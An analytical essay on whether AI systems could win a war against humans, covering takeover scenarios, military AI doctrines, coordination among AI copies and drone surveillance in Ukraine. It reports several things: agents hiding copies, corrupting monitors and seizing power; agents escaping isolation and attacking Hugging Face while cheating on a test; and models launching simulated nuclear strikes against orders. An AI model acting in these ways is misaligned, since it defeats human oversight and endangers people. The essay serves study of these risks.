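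Both sides are partly right, because the outcome depends on how many systems stay loyal and whether people can tell which ones. Suppose a tenth of a country's million AI workers rebel. If the other 900,000 keep working, the country has nine loyal workers for each rebel. But if they are all copies of the same model, the government can't easily know that the rest are safe. It might switch them all off and fight without AI, which would help the rebels greatly even if no other copy had joined them.

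### RAND's four competitions

Research on AI-equipped armies gives some idea of how much AI systems could help their owners, provided they stayed loyal. In January 2026, RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, published a report by Zachary Burdette and six co-authors. The report, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, 2026), divides war into four contests and considers how AI could change each of them:

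- large numbers of cheap forces against small numbers of better ones
- hiding against finding
- centralised against decentralised command
- attack against defence in computer networks

The authors call their work a conceptual framework and a preliminary assessment. They reason from military history, a First World War-era mathematical model of attrition, and limits on what any computer can work out in time. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes their subject as war once AI has removed human brainpower as a bottleneck, so they are looking beyond today's systems. They also advise armed forces today, because they think militaries can start to exploit some of these trends before the technology matures.

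They expect cheap, numerous forces to become more effective relative to expensive ones, hiding to become harder but remain possible, and mission command to survive. They advise the US military to use AI to field forces in large numbers, deceive opponents, support mission command and resist hacking. ScienceBlog adds that they consider organisation as big a challenge as technology, and that the advantage might go to whoever manages the transition best. CSET also holds that new equipment isn't enough.

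Burdette and colleagues' findings on computer networks bear on Karnofsky's scenario, where AI systems escape control through security holes. Attackers now have an advantage because they need to find only one flaw in millions of lines of code, while defenders have to protect everything. The researchers think AI could reduce that advantage in the long term, mainly by helping programmers remove flaws before they release software. That would make escape harder. But RAND's summary, reprinted by Homeland Security News Wire, also warns that attackers will always be able to penetrate some networks. AI systems that guard a network become targets themselves, and an attacker who took over one of them could gain access to everything it protected. An AI system could also try to escape before the better code arrived.

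In most of these contests, both sides have AI. The hiding side uses it to run things like decoys and fake radio traffic, and the finding side uses it to sort through them. The summary advises the United States to plan for sophisticated opponents that adapt, and not to count on an unassailable lead from adopting AI first. The report therefore doesn't directly test how a human-only defender would do against an AI-equipped attacker. Some of its comparisons are closer to that case, such as its estimate that a robotic fighter would cost 4.7 times less than a crewed Chinese J-20, but we can't infer who would win a war from the price of an aircraft.

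The findings that favour defenders are the hardest to apply to a human-only force. People have run deceptions without AI, such as the phantom armies that helped conceal the plans for D-Day, but they would struggle to direct thousands of decoys at once against a machine that checked every image. In Karnofsky's scenario, the human side might start the war with AI systems directing the decoys and lose them when those systems changed sides.

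## The case that victory would go to states that field AI first

Burdette and colleagues mostly assume that both sides in a war will have AI. Other writers expect one state to get so far ahead that its opponents' AI hardly matters. They see one country's power over all the others as the danger, or the prize. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this the dominance doctrine. Under this doctrine, AI systems take over AI research, so even a small lead keeps growing. The leading country then uses its lead to develop new weapons and the factories to build them, and with these it disarms its opponents or makes them give in. The doctrine also assumes that the country can keep its AI under control.

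Most people who hold this view have superintelligence in mind, and human-level AI matters to them mainly as a way to reach it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine an AI system that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed and is copied 10,000 times. Even if the copies made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. On this view, a state with human-level AI would therefore win later, once those systems had built better ones.

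### The Gulf War as a model

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the military argument in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. His example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, roughly as many troops and tanks as the coalition, and plenty of time to prepare its defences. Aschenbrenner writes that attackers would normally have needed three or five times the defenders' numbers, but the coalition destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. He puts the losses at 292 dead and 31 tanks for the coalition, and 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks for Iraq. He credits a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, which gave the coalition guided weapons, early stealth aircraft, and tank sights with longer range at night and in dust storms.

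The coalition's death toll fits Biddle's figure of about 240 killed by enemy action, if Aschenbrenner's total includes accidents. Aschenbrenner gives only a rough range for Iraqi deaths. The tank figures imply that Iraq lost about 100 tanks for each one the coalition lost. Shulman gave a similar ratio from memory, which is weak confirmation. But even if Iraq lost half as many tanks, the ratio would still be about 50 to one, so the argument doesn't depend on the exact number.

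The 100-hour figure is more misleading. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Les Aspin Was Dead Right*, the war lasted 43 days, and the ground attack took up only the last 100 hours, after more than five weeks of bombing. The size of the Iraqi army was also deceptive. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that Saddam Hussein had reached his numbers by conscripting every fit man between 18 and 40, and that bombs and artillery frightened ordinary infantrymen into deserting or surrendering. Together with the badly prepared positions that Biddle described, these conditions mean that technology explains less of the result.

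Still, the outcome surprised people who knew all this. According to American Heritage's *From Saigon to Desert Storm* (2026), Iraq had 900,000 soldiers, and few people even at the Pentagon expected such a one-sided war. Aschenbrenner is right that experts can badly underestimate the effect of a technological lead.

But the coalition's lead was in weapons it had already built and crews who had trained with them. The historian Carter Malkasian, writing for NIDS, Japan's defence research institute, notes that American forces introduced laser-guided bombs towards the end of the Vietnam War. They acquired larger numbers during the 1970s and 1980s, so the invention took nearly two decades to contribute to the victory in Iraq.

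Winning the war didn't give the coalition control of Iraq either. According to a U.S. Air Force history, the coalition's commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, agreed after the fighting not to shoot down Iraqi helicopters over areas where his troops weren't present. Saddam used helicopter gunships to crush uprisings in the south and north. The coalition hadn't set out to remove him, but a state that wanted lasting dominance would have to remove the leaders it defeated.

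### How long a lead would have to be

Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's advantage over Iraq. He expects a century of military progress in less than a decade, which means research at least ten times faster than today's. In each year of its lead, the first country would do ten years' work while its rival did one:

years of lead × (10 − 1) = years of technology gained

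At this rate, a one-year lead would put the country only nine years ahead, a two-year lead 18 years, and a three-year lead 27 years, which is about the gap he sees in the Gulf War. So his estimate of the lead needed is reasonable at the upper end and doubtful at the lower end.

He also says a lead of "mere months" could be decisive. Three months at the same rate would gain a little over two years of technology. To gain 20 years in that time, research would have to run about 80 times faster than the rival's. Aschenbrenner instead argues that months could be enough because they might separate roughly human-level systems from much more capable ones. The first superhuman systems might then win before the leading country had deployed them widely. They could shut down an opponent's forces by hacking, threaten its leaders with small drone swarms, or design biological weapons. This argument depends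 on superhuman ability, so it gives little support to the idea that a short lead in human-level AI would win a war.

Even a state with a long lead in AI has to turn that lead into equipment that soldiers or machines can use. Senior national security figures interviewed for *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) often called adoption the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, compared an army that can't absorb AI to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut.

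Pruet and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, also show how far research could outpace shipbuilding. Suppose that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing progress ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress. The last of the twelve Columbia-class submarines would not yet have gone on its first deployment, but the science would then be 50 years beyond what planners expected by the end of the submarines' service. A country that far behind would be in trouble. But the leader would struggle too if it tried to build a fleet around each discovery, because the next one would arrive before the shipyards had finished.

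Aschenbrenner thinks robot factories could raise economic growth to tens of percent a year. At 30% a year, an economy takes about 2.6 years to double. Robot factories would therefore help a country that was several years ahead much more than one that was a few months ahead.

The political scientist James Fearon gives further reasons for doubt in his essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He argues that some things would be hard for any AI system to predict, however clever. If a general privately tosses a coin to choose between two routes, no system can know the choice before he sends the order. Large operations also depend on too many interactions to forecast with confidence. An attempt to destroy all of an opponent's nuclear weapons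 at once would be a unique event that nobody could rehearse, so leaders would struggle to tell whether an AI system's prediction of success was reliable.

The Gulf War shows that leaders will attack without a reliable forecast. The coalition attacked Iraq although few people expected the result. But Iraq couldn't destroy American cities in return, and Fearon thinks the risk of such retaliation would still deter an invasion of a nuclear power.

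### Rivals who copy or strike first

The leading state also has to keep its rivals from catching up, and Aschenbrenner believes the United States could fail to do so. He thinks China may be able to make good enough AI chips in large numbers, and notes that in a decade it added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. China could also steal American research, or the trained parameters of a finished model, which are all a thief needs to run a copy. He wants AI companies to tighten their security immediately.

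Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on policy, says in the RAND and Perry World House essays that leading companies are far from able to stop skilled state hackers. He cites a reported break-in at OpenAI in 2023 and the alleged theft of trade secrets from Google. Even if the United States stays ahead, he expects other states to be close behind, limited mainly by how much computing power they have.

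If he's right, theft would narrow the gap in quality more than the gap in numbers. A country that stole a human-level system but had a tenth of the chips could run only about a tenth as many copies. That shortfall could matter a great deal in a long war, although a smaller AI workforce might be enough to defend a well-prepared country.

The early nuclear age is a poor precedent for quick dominance. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), the United States had more and better nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union through the 1940s and 1950s, then lost much of that advantage from the early 1960s. It didn't use its lead to disarm the Soviet Union. Aschenbrenner could reply that superintelligence, unlike nuclear weapons, would let the leader disarm its opponent without taking significant losses, but his claim would then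 depend on weapons that don't exist yet.

Hendrycks and his co-authors, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, agree that a lead might bring dominance, and they distinguish two degrees of it. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could defeat opponents by conventional means or cyberattacks but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also remove the nuclear threat, for instance by finding every submarine and mobile launcher, and could then impose its will on its rivals.

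Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to prevent this. A state that built and controlled such a system would have its rivals at its mercy, and if it lost control, everyone would be in danger. Rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" and believe that it already exists. A rival could begin by spying, then quietly spoil a training run, cut power to a data centre through a cyberattack, and bomb the site as a last resort. Burying the site would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, and the project would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees.

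The historical examples they cite give this mixed support. Bertrand Russell's proposal for preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and American plans in the early 1960s to cripple China's nuclear programme were never carried out. The Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iran's nuclear equipment, is a better precedent, but Iran couldn't retaliate as a great power could.

A rival also has to know when to act. Large data centres are visible to satellites, but the political scientist Sarah Kreps points out that most progress in AI is hidden in data, private code and computing clusters. States that can't judge how far a rival has got will tend to assume the worst. Kreps therefore thinks a fast race with visible progress might be safer than a slow and secret one. Brundage disagrees about speed, because competitors in a hurry neglect safety. He warns that a state could feel overwhelming pressure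 to strike first if it believed a rival would soon be able to disable its nuclear weapons.

The belief that victory would go to the first states to field AI could lead to war even if it were false. A country's bid for dominance could start a war before its AI had produced any new weapons, and both sides would fight it with the forces they have today.

### How states could hand their forces to machines

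The dominance doctrine assumes that the winning state commands its AI. But the race could also produce the automated armies of Shulman's scenario, so machines would hold the weapons without having fought for them. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the handover to AI as a long series of sensible decisions, each saving time or money. Eventually, a military that removed its AI would lose to one that had kept it, so no government could safely go back.

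In *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (Center for a New American Security, 2026), Scharre describes how militaries could come to rely on AI in battle. A large drone swarm would change its attack faster than human defenders could respond, so the defenders would automate too. As machines took over analysing intelligence and choosing targets, people would no longer be able to check everything the machines did and would have to trust them.

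Armies sometimes stop using a weapon that proves unsafe. In 2003 the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. After the second, according to Scharre, the military effectively stopped using Patriot for the rest of the invasion of Iraq. It could do without the system because it was winning easily. A country under heavy missile attack might have accepted the risk and kept using it.

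Human soldiers are also a check on their commanders, because they can refuse orders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns that machines could replace soldiers and obey a single person or a small group. According to the report, armed forces are likely to be cautious about this, but competition could rush them into it. The report is mainly about people seizing power, but the lack of soldiers who could refuse orders would also help an AI system that had stopped obeying anyone.

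*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a hypothetical scenario in which the machines never rebel. States replace soldiers with drones to save lives and money, then give AI systems almost complete control because only they can direct tens of millions of drones at once. Leaders who want to look tough program the drones to attack whenever an opponent crosses a certain line. One automatic response triggers another, and the drones fight until almost everyone is dead. People lose control of their forces, but no machine wins. Critch and Tsimerman present this as a possibility that people can still avoid.

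Some experiments suggest that the danger of escalation is real. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 study in which researchers put five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of imaginary countries. All five escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. These models are now out of date and were playing a game, so the results don't show how often a deployed system would do the same, but they are a reason to test military AI carefully.

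Fujimoto and Benz also list "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose control of large systems they depend on, such as the economy or the state, among the military risks that arms control should address. In August 2026, Ajeya Cotra, whose computing estimates Karnofsky used, connected this slow loss with a deliberate takeover. She had just helped investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. She thinks that within about six months, leading AI agents will probably be able to keep copies of themselves running secretly inside an AI company. They might then corrupt the company's monitoring, and after that the next models it built. By then, governments and armed forces might depend completely on those models, and the agents could seize "hard power".

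Cotra's six-month figure covers only the first step. Each later step requires people to keep trusting and expanding the compromised systems. The agents in the July attack were also only trying to cheat on a test. But if armed forces did come to depend on such models, Cotra's route would avoid the riskiest stage of Karnofsky's plan, when governments could still attack the machines' base. It would also bypass trenches and minefields, which don't protect an army from its own drones.

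The US military is still some way from that kind of dependence. Its programme to connect sensors and commanders across the services uses AI to sort and analyse incoming information. The Pentagon also plans to connect nuclear command and communications to this programme. Fujimoto and Benz report that the programme still lacked a framework to guide spending and measure progress in 2025, when the US Government Accountability Office recommended creating one. Scharre expects the change in warfare to take decades, and blames bureaucracy, slow purchasing and military culture for the delay.

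Competitive pressure was already visible in March 2026, when the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, were in an escalating dispute over limits on the model's use. According to CNAS, the Pentagon argued that it needed the most capable AI without such limits to stay ahead of competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned against mass surveillance at home and weapons that choose whom to kill on their own. The Pentagon's reason for wanting fewer limits was the competition that Hendrycks and colleagues expect to drive the handover of control to AI, although the dispute doesn't show that any commander had given Claude control of weapons.

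## Would many AI systems act as one force?

Karnofsky's argument requires an enormous number of AI systems to act as one side, and he assumes that they would. People who expect machines to coordinate better than soldiers usually point to four advantages. Copies start with the same skills, what one copy learns can be passed to all the others, messages between them take almost no effort, and copies may share aims and so need less policing. Some of these claims have much better support than others.

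The claim about skills is the safest, since a developer can copy one well-trained system into every vehicle able to run it. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, extended this idea to emulations, which are hypothetical software models of individual human brains. Someone could train thousands or millions of copies of one emulation in different ways, test them all, and make the next generation from whichever did best. They could also save an emulation while it was rested and alert, start a fresh copy for each short job, and delete it afterwards. Language models already work a little like this, since each new session starts from the same saved file.

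AI systems can also message each other with little effort, but a message only helps if the recipient understands it and acts on it. In experiments, AI agents have often failed to do so.

### Sharing weights, notes and a live picture

For machines, pooling knowledge may mean sharing weights, notes or a live picture of the situation. Current AI systems do some of these much more than others.

Weights are the parameters that training adjusts. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, describes how copies can learn together by sharing them. Thousands of identical copies each study different data. For each copy, a learning rule works out how much every weight should change to reduce that copy's mistakes. The system then averages the changes and gives every copy the result:

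new weight = old weight + average change across all copies

The copies are now identical again, and each has learned from data that only one of them saw. People can't do this, because no two brains are wired alike. A teacher has to put knowledge into words or actions for a pupil to imitate, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process." He thinks weight sharing is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

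Developers use this method during training. After they release a model, its weights normally stay fixed, so a copy that finds a trick in one session doesn't change the others. To spread the trick, the developer has to collect records of the session, train a new version and release it.

Sharing weights would also be awkward during a battle. If a model has a trillion weights of two bytes each, a full set of changes is two terabytes, which would take about 44 hours to send over a link carrying 100 megabits a second. Compression could shorten that a great deal, but it would probably still be easier for drones to send back selected recordings of their fights and load a newly trained version when they returned to base. A lesson might then reach the whole force in days, which is slow for a battle but very fast by the standards of human armies.

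Systems from different companies couldn't share what they learned in this way, because a particular weight in one model has no counterpart in another.

Today's AI agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools, mostly share what they learn through notes. A note is anything a copy writes down for others, such as a message, a shared file or a task list. Notes travel quickly, and agents built on different models can read them. But a copy can't write down everything it knows, and the reader has to find the note, understand it and believe it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "coordination tax", because agents lose information whenever they compress what they know into messages.

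A live picture is a current view of the whole situation that every unit shares, like a map that immediately shows what each drone sees. Language-model agents don't get this view just by being copies of the same model. Each one works from its own record of what it has read and done, and these records diverge. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents' versions of the world overlapped by only 34% after ten interactions. Engineers can build a shared map with ordinary software, as long as the radio links survive jamming, but a human army could use one too.

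### Would copies want the same things?

An army needs its soldiers to follow orders even when disobeying would be safer. Shulman thought copied minds could solve this problem. Every copy of a saved emulation starts with the same motives and loyalties, and its makers could check these beforehand by testing copies in staged situations and examining the software. Experience might change a copy's values, so the makers would replace each copy after a short period of work with a fresh one from the same saved state. Shulman imagined staffing an entire military, bureaucracy and police force in this way. He called groups whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group's aims "superorganisms".

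One of his examples is a war between two powers with weapons of mass destruction. A surprise attack would completely destroy one side, but that side's retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. Those odds would appall people who care about their own survival. A superorganism could treat the losses as routine deletion and replace the lost copies once it had built new hardware. The threat of retaliation might therefore not deter it, although the example assumes that enough industry would survive to build the hardware.

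The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that copies with identical values could still coordinate badly. Loyalty and common values are easier to maintain in a team or a firm than in a nation, and he expected the same of copied minds. Copies that do different jobs adapt to those jobs, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. The single copy that is best on average may be worse at each job than a specialist. A group that keeps deleting its members before they can diverge also loses the new ideas that variety brings. Hanson thought contracts, trade and property rights would achieve most of the coordination Shulman wanted. He conceded that copies of one highly trained worker could coordinate "a bit better" because they would agree on values more easily.

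Shulman's argument is more convincing about obedience than about cooperation, because fresh copies of an AI system might never desert but could still drive into each other's line of fire.

Whether copies of an AI system would cooperate also depends on what they value. A commenter on Hanson's post noted that copies which all put themselves first would gain little from having the same values. For example, two copies that each want to finish their own task come into conflict when both need the same computer. Copies of a language model can also end up with different aims, because they start with the same weights but get different instructions and read different material.

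### Trust between systems with different owners

The revolt that Karnofsky imagines in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* would include copies of one model, but also systems that come from different developers and might have incompatible goals.

An AI system invited to join such a revolt would have good reasons to hesitate. The invitation might be a test by a company's security team. Even if it was genuine, the rebels might turn on their allies after winning. Joining early would also be dangerous if the others didn't follow, so each system would have a reason to wait for the rest.

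To trust one another, the systems would need to know which model they were dealing with and what that model would do once it had power. Cryptography could help them identify the model. But nobody yet has a reliable way to read a model's aims from its weights, and if somebody found one, people could use it to check every system they owned.

Shulman proposed a way for two groups of emulations that distrusted each other to keep an agreement. They would form joint inspection teams with copies from both sides, and run each team inside a program whose code anyone could read. The inspectors could send only short, public messages, so that nobody could hide signals in them, and each inspector could raise the alarm independently. The groups would also regularly reset the inspectors to a saved state, so that they couldn't use what they had seen to plan an attack. Because these arrangements rely on openness,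 human governments could insist on similar ones for AI systems much more easily than rebels could set them up in secret.

Each copy of a model can guess what another copy would do by considering what it would do itself, which helps them coordinate. People can also use this similarity, by sending one copy a fake invitation to rebel and seeing whether it accepts. This test fails if the model can tell a fake invitation from a real one, and its owners may not know whether it can. Still, it seems that copies of one widely used model could join forces more easily than models from several companies.

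### Shared blind spots

Copies with the same skills also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a decoy has a one in five chance of fooling an observer. If five observers judge it independently, the chance that it fools all five is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If the observers are identical copies looking at the same image, the decoy will usually fool all of them or none, so the chance that it fools all five stays close to one in five.

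Copies of an AI system would be less likely to all make the same mistake if they saw a situation from different angles. But an opponent who found a trick that worked on one copy could try it along the whole front. The machines could recover by sharing a correction with every copy, but somebody would have to notice the mistake first, and the copies might all miss it for the same reason. Human soldiers also share blind spots because they train from the same manuals, but they differ from one another more than copies do.

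Discussion among the copies may not help much. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) describes experiments in which language models discussed reasoning problems in groups of three. The models adopted their peers' errors at rates of about 60 to 80%, depending on the task. Adding two members made little difference. On the Wason task, a classic logic puzzle, discussion raised the average score from 0.72 to 0.79 in groups of three and to 0.80 in groups of five. According to research summarised in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), pressure to agree can also lead debating agents to drop a correct minority view.

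A commander could reduce the danger by mixing models from several developers, because a single deception would then be less likely to fool the entire force. But the different models couldn't average their weights and would have less reason to trust one another, so the commander would lose some of the advantages of copying.

### Experiments on teams of agents

Since 2025, researchers have run many experiments on how well language-model agents work together, mostly on software and puzzles. The early results were poor. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied seven popular systems on more than 200 tasks and found failure rates between 41% and 86.7%. It sorted the failures into 14 types, some caused by poor design, such as unclear roles, and others by breakdowns between agents or a lack of checking at the end. The models used, such as GPT-4o, are now far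 out of date, and a high failure rate doesn't show that a single agent would have done better.

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) compared how well 32 models solved small mazes alone and in pairs. In the paired test, two copies of a model each received a map with about half the squares hidden, and they had to agree on every move. Most models did worse with a copy of themselves than alone with both maps. In one run, two copies of Grok 3 misunderstood each other's coordinates because one gave the row first and the other the column. The start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), look the same in either order, so the second copy had no early sign of the mix-up. OpenAI's o3 avoided such mistakes by proposing a clear scheme in its first message.

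The copies had the same skills but still had to agree on what their words meant. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) later found the same kind of loss in pairs of agents with different information, on tasks that either agent could have solved alone. Some agents invented facts that neither agent in the pair had stated.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found similar results in programming. It set 652 tasks in which two agents each added a feature to the same program. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent doing both jobs. Sending messages reduced clashes between the agents' edits but didn't raise the success rate. The agents often sent vague or late messages, failed to answer direct questions, and broke promises about what they would change.

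Whether a team of AI agents does better than a single agent depends a good deal on how easily the work divides. Kim and colleagues compared 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, giving each team the same total computing budget as a single agent. Teams did up to 80.8% better than one agent on financial analysis, where agents could take separate parts, and up to 70% worse on planning, where each step depended on earlier ones. Adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent scored above about 45%. Errors grew 17.2 times when agents worked independently with no one checking, compared with 4.4 times under a central coordinator.

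An equal budget puts teams at a disadvantage, because each agent gets less computing power as the team grows. The owner of a machine army might be willing to pay for more. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) tested teams that could spend more than a lone agent. The agents received a working program without its source code and had to write one that behaved the same way. Teams of GPT-5.6 agents beat the lone agent but cost three to seven times as much. Adding agents to explore the program and plan the work kept helping, but adding coders and checkers beyond four helped little. More coders split the program into more files, which the lead agent then had to fit together.

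Having more machines might help with some military tasks more than others. Thousands of drones could search separate areas with little communication, but a combined attack requires units to coordinate their actions. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) found that agents did comparatively well when one could start a job and another could finish it a little later. Overall, though, the teams scored only about 6% at every level of difficulty, and larger models weren't reliably better at coordinating.

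*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested some of the largest teams. Each agent served a different person, but all of them depended on a shared resource. The paper compared these teams with a single agent that coordinated everyone's requests. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

| Task | Agents in the team | Single coordinator | Team that could send messages |
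|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing an overnight computing budget | 4 to 16 | 64% | 30% |
| Getting code changes accepted before a deadline | 4 | 92% | 81% |
| Fitting urgent patients into a full clinic | 17 to 52 | 84.3% | 70.5% |

When the teams sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that ever acted fell from 82% to 25%. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents did better when they couldn't message each other and had to rely only on the calendar and shared patient notes.

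Fairly simple changes removed much of the problem. Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic agents to fit urgent patients into the day's calendar, to act on information from any caller, and to finish the booking before ending the call. The Opus 5 team then reached 95.3%, well above the single coordinator's score. Adding a lead agent improved the budget-sharing teams at every size.

Because these agents served different people, the experiment is a poor guide to copies with a common cause. It does suggest that easy communication doesn't produce coordination by itself, and that a few clear rules can. Armies drill their soldiers partly for this reason, and a developer could give the same rules to every copy at once. So the experiments are evidence that copies don't coordinate automatically, but they don't show how well machines could coordinate after training. Most of the experiments also compare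 a team with a single agent. To learn which side would coordinate better in a war, researchers would have to compare machine teams with trained human staffs.

Agents have also coordinated in much larger numbers without anyone asking them to. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated pooled their work in over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by staff of the AI-testing organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research.

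This makes Karnofsky's assumption about coordination more plausible than it was in 2022. But the agents belonged to one company and had similar problems to solve, so they had more reason to cooperate than systems with rival owners would. The incident also can't show how well machines would coordinate in a physical war, because the agents acted only on computers. They didn't have to keep working while an enemy bombed their data centre, replace lost vehicles, or bring hundreds of drones to the same place at the same time.

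## Can defenders still hide from machine surveillance?

Machines that coordinated well would still have to find the people they were fighting. Some American officials expected sensors to lift the fog of war. In 1996 General Ronald Fogelman, then head of the US Air Force, predicted that in the first quarter of the 21st century armed forces would be able to track and attack anything that moved, anywhere on Earth (quoted in Lin (2025), *More Data Is Not the Answer*). That period is now over, and the prediction has come close to true only in places such as the front line in Ukraine.

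### From a sensor to a target

A surveillance system has to complete several steps before anyone can fire at what it sees.

1. Cameras, radar, heat sensors and radio receivers collect data, most of it about empty ground.
2. A person or a program detects possible targets in the data, such as a warm shape under some trees.
3. The system works out which reports refer to the same object and combines them, which engineers call fusion.
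4. It estimates where the object is between sightings. The running estimate is called a track.
5. Someone decides whether the object is worth attacking and assigns a weapon that can reach it in time.

Combining data from several sensors, known as fusion, can find targets that, according to *Detection Systems Information Fusion* (Bath, Boswell and colleagues, 2005), no single sensor could practically find. Suppose a camera searches a million patches of ground, 100 of which contain a tank. Its software recognises 90% of the tanks but also mistakes one empty patch in a thousand for a tank, so it reports 90 tanks and about 1,000 false alarms. A radar with the same error rates then checks every reported patch. If its mistakes are unrelated to the camera's, 81 tanks and about one false alarm remain.

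People used to do most of the detecting and matching, and they couldn't keep up. This overload led the Pentagon to start Project Maven, which uses AI to sift sensor data, according to Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026). Ukraine's systems process over 600,000 reports of enemy positions a month, or about 14 a minute, according to Issues in Science and Technology (2026). The US military also used AI to combine intelligence, rank targets and plan groups of strikes in its 2026 campaign against Iran, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026).

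Human-level AI would remove another bottleneck, the need for people to watch drone video. People pilot most of the drones in Ukraine remotely (Scharre 2024, *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*), so someone has to watch each feed. Copies of an AI system could watch all of them without getting tired.

Software can't detect what the sensors didn't record. A heat camera can't detect a soldier under two metres of earth, and cloud blocks ordinary satellite cameras. Radar works through cloud, but a satellite in low orbit is above any one place for only a few minutes at a time.

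Tracks also go out of date quickly. One minute after the last sighting, a lorry driving at 40 km/h could be anywhere in an area of about 1.4 square kilometres. After ten minutes, the area is about 140 square kilometres. Roads narrow the search, but surveillance can still lose a moving vehicle during a short gap in coverage.

### How much drones see in Ukraine

Soldiers in Ukraine use the name "kill zone" for the strip of land on either side of the front. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, defines it as the area where large numbers of reconnaissance and attack drones put people and equipment at particular risk. Estimates of its depth vary, and most come from Ukrainian officials or officers. The table draws on Večernji list's *Ukrajinska 'zona smrti' se širi* (2026), Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's eastern kill zone is 25 km deep* (2026), Kyiv Independent's *302,000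 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026) and NPR's *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (2026).

| Date | Who gave the estimate | Depth | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | President Volodymyr Zelensky | 10 to 20 km | Večernji list |
| June 2026 | Ukraine's deputy foreign minister | 20 to 40 km | Večernji list |
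| June 2026 | Ukrainian estimates for the worst sectors | up to 50 km | Večernji list |
| July 2026 | Commander of the 7th Airborne Assault Corps | 20 to 25 km | Euromaidan Press |
| September 2026 | Spokesman for Ukraine's Joint Forces | 20 km | Kyiv Independent |
| October 2026 | NPR | 16 to 32 km | NPR |

The estimates differ partly because the danger fades gradually with distance from the front, so the zone has no sharp edge. They also cover different sectors. Still, they suggest that the zone has grown since 2025.

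Drones now cause most of the casualties in the war in Ukraine. The French Institute of International Relations put their share at under 10% in 2022 and up to 80% in 2025, according to The Star's *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026). Rob Lee, an analyst who lives in Ukraine, also gave NPR a figure of 80%. Ukraine's General Staff counted 46,230 Russian soldiers killed or irrecoverably wounded in September 2026 and attributed 32,739 (about 71%) to drones.

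The Ukrainian figures come from one side in the war. The defence ministry says it has a video of each drone hit, which makes the count harder to invent, but a video often can't show how badly a soldier was hurt. Units also earn points for verified hits and exchange the points for drones and other equipment, so they have a reason to claim as many hits as they can. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports a figure of 95% from former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov. That figure is a share of battlefield strikes and isn't comparable with the casualty figures, because many strikes hit nobody.

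None of these numbers measures how many soldiers the drones failed to find, and some clearly stay hidden for a long time. In Večernji list's *Smrtonosna zona duga oko 20 km gdje se vode najžešće bitke* (2025), the Ukrainian analyst Mykola Bielieskov mentions men who spent 60 to 165 days in a row at the very front.

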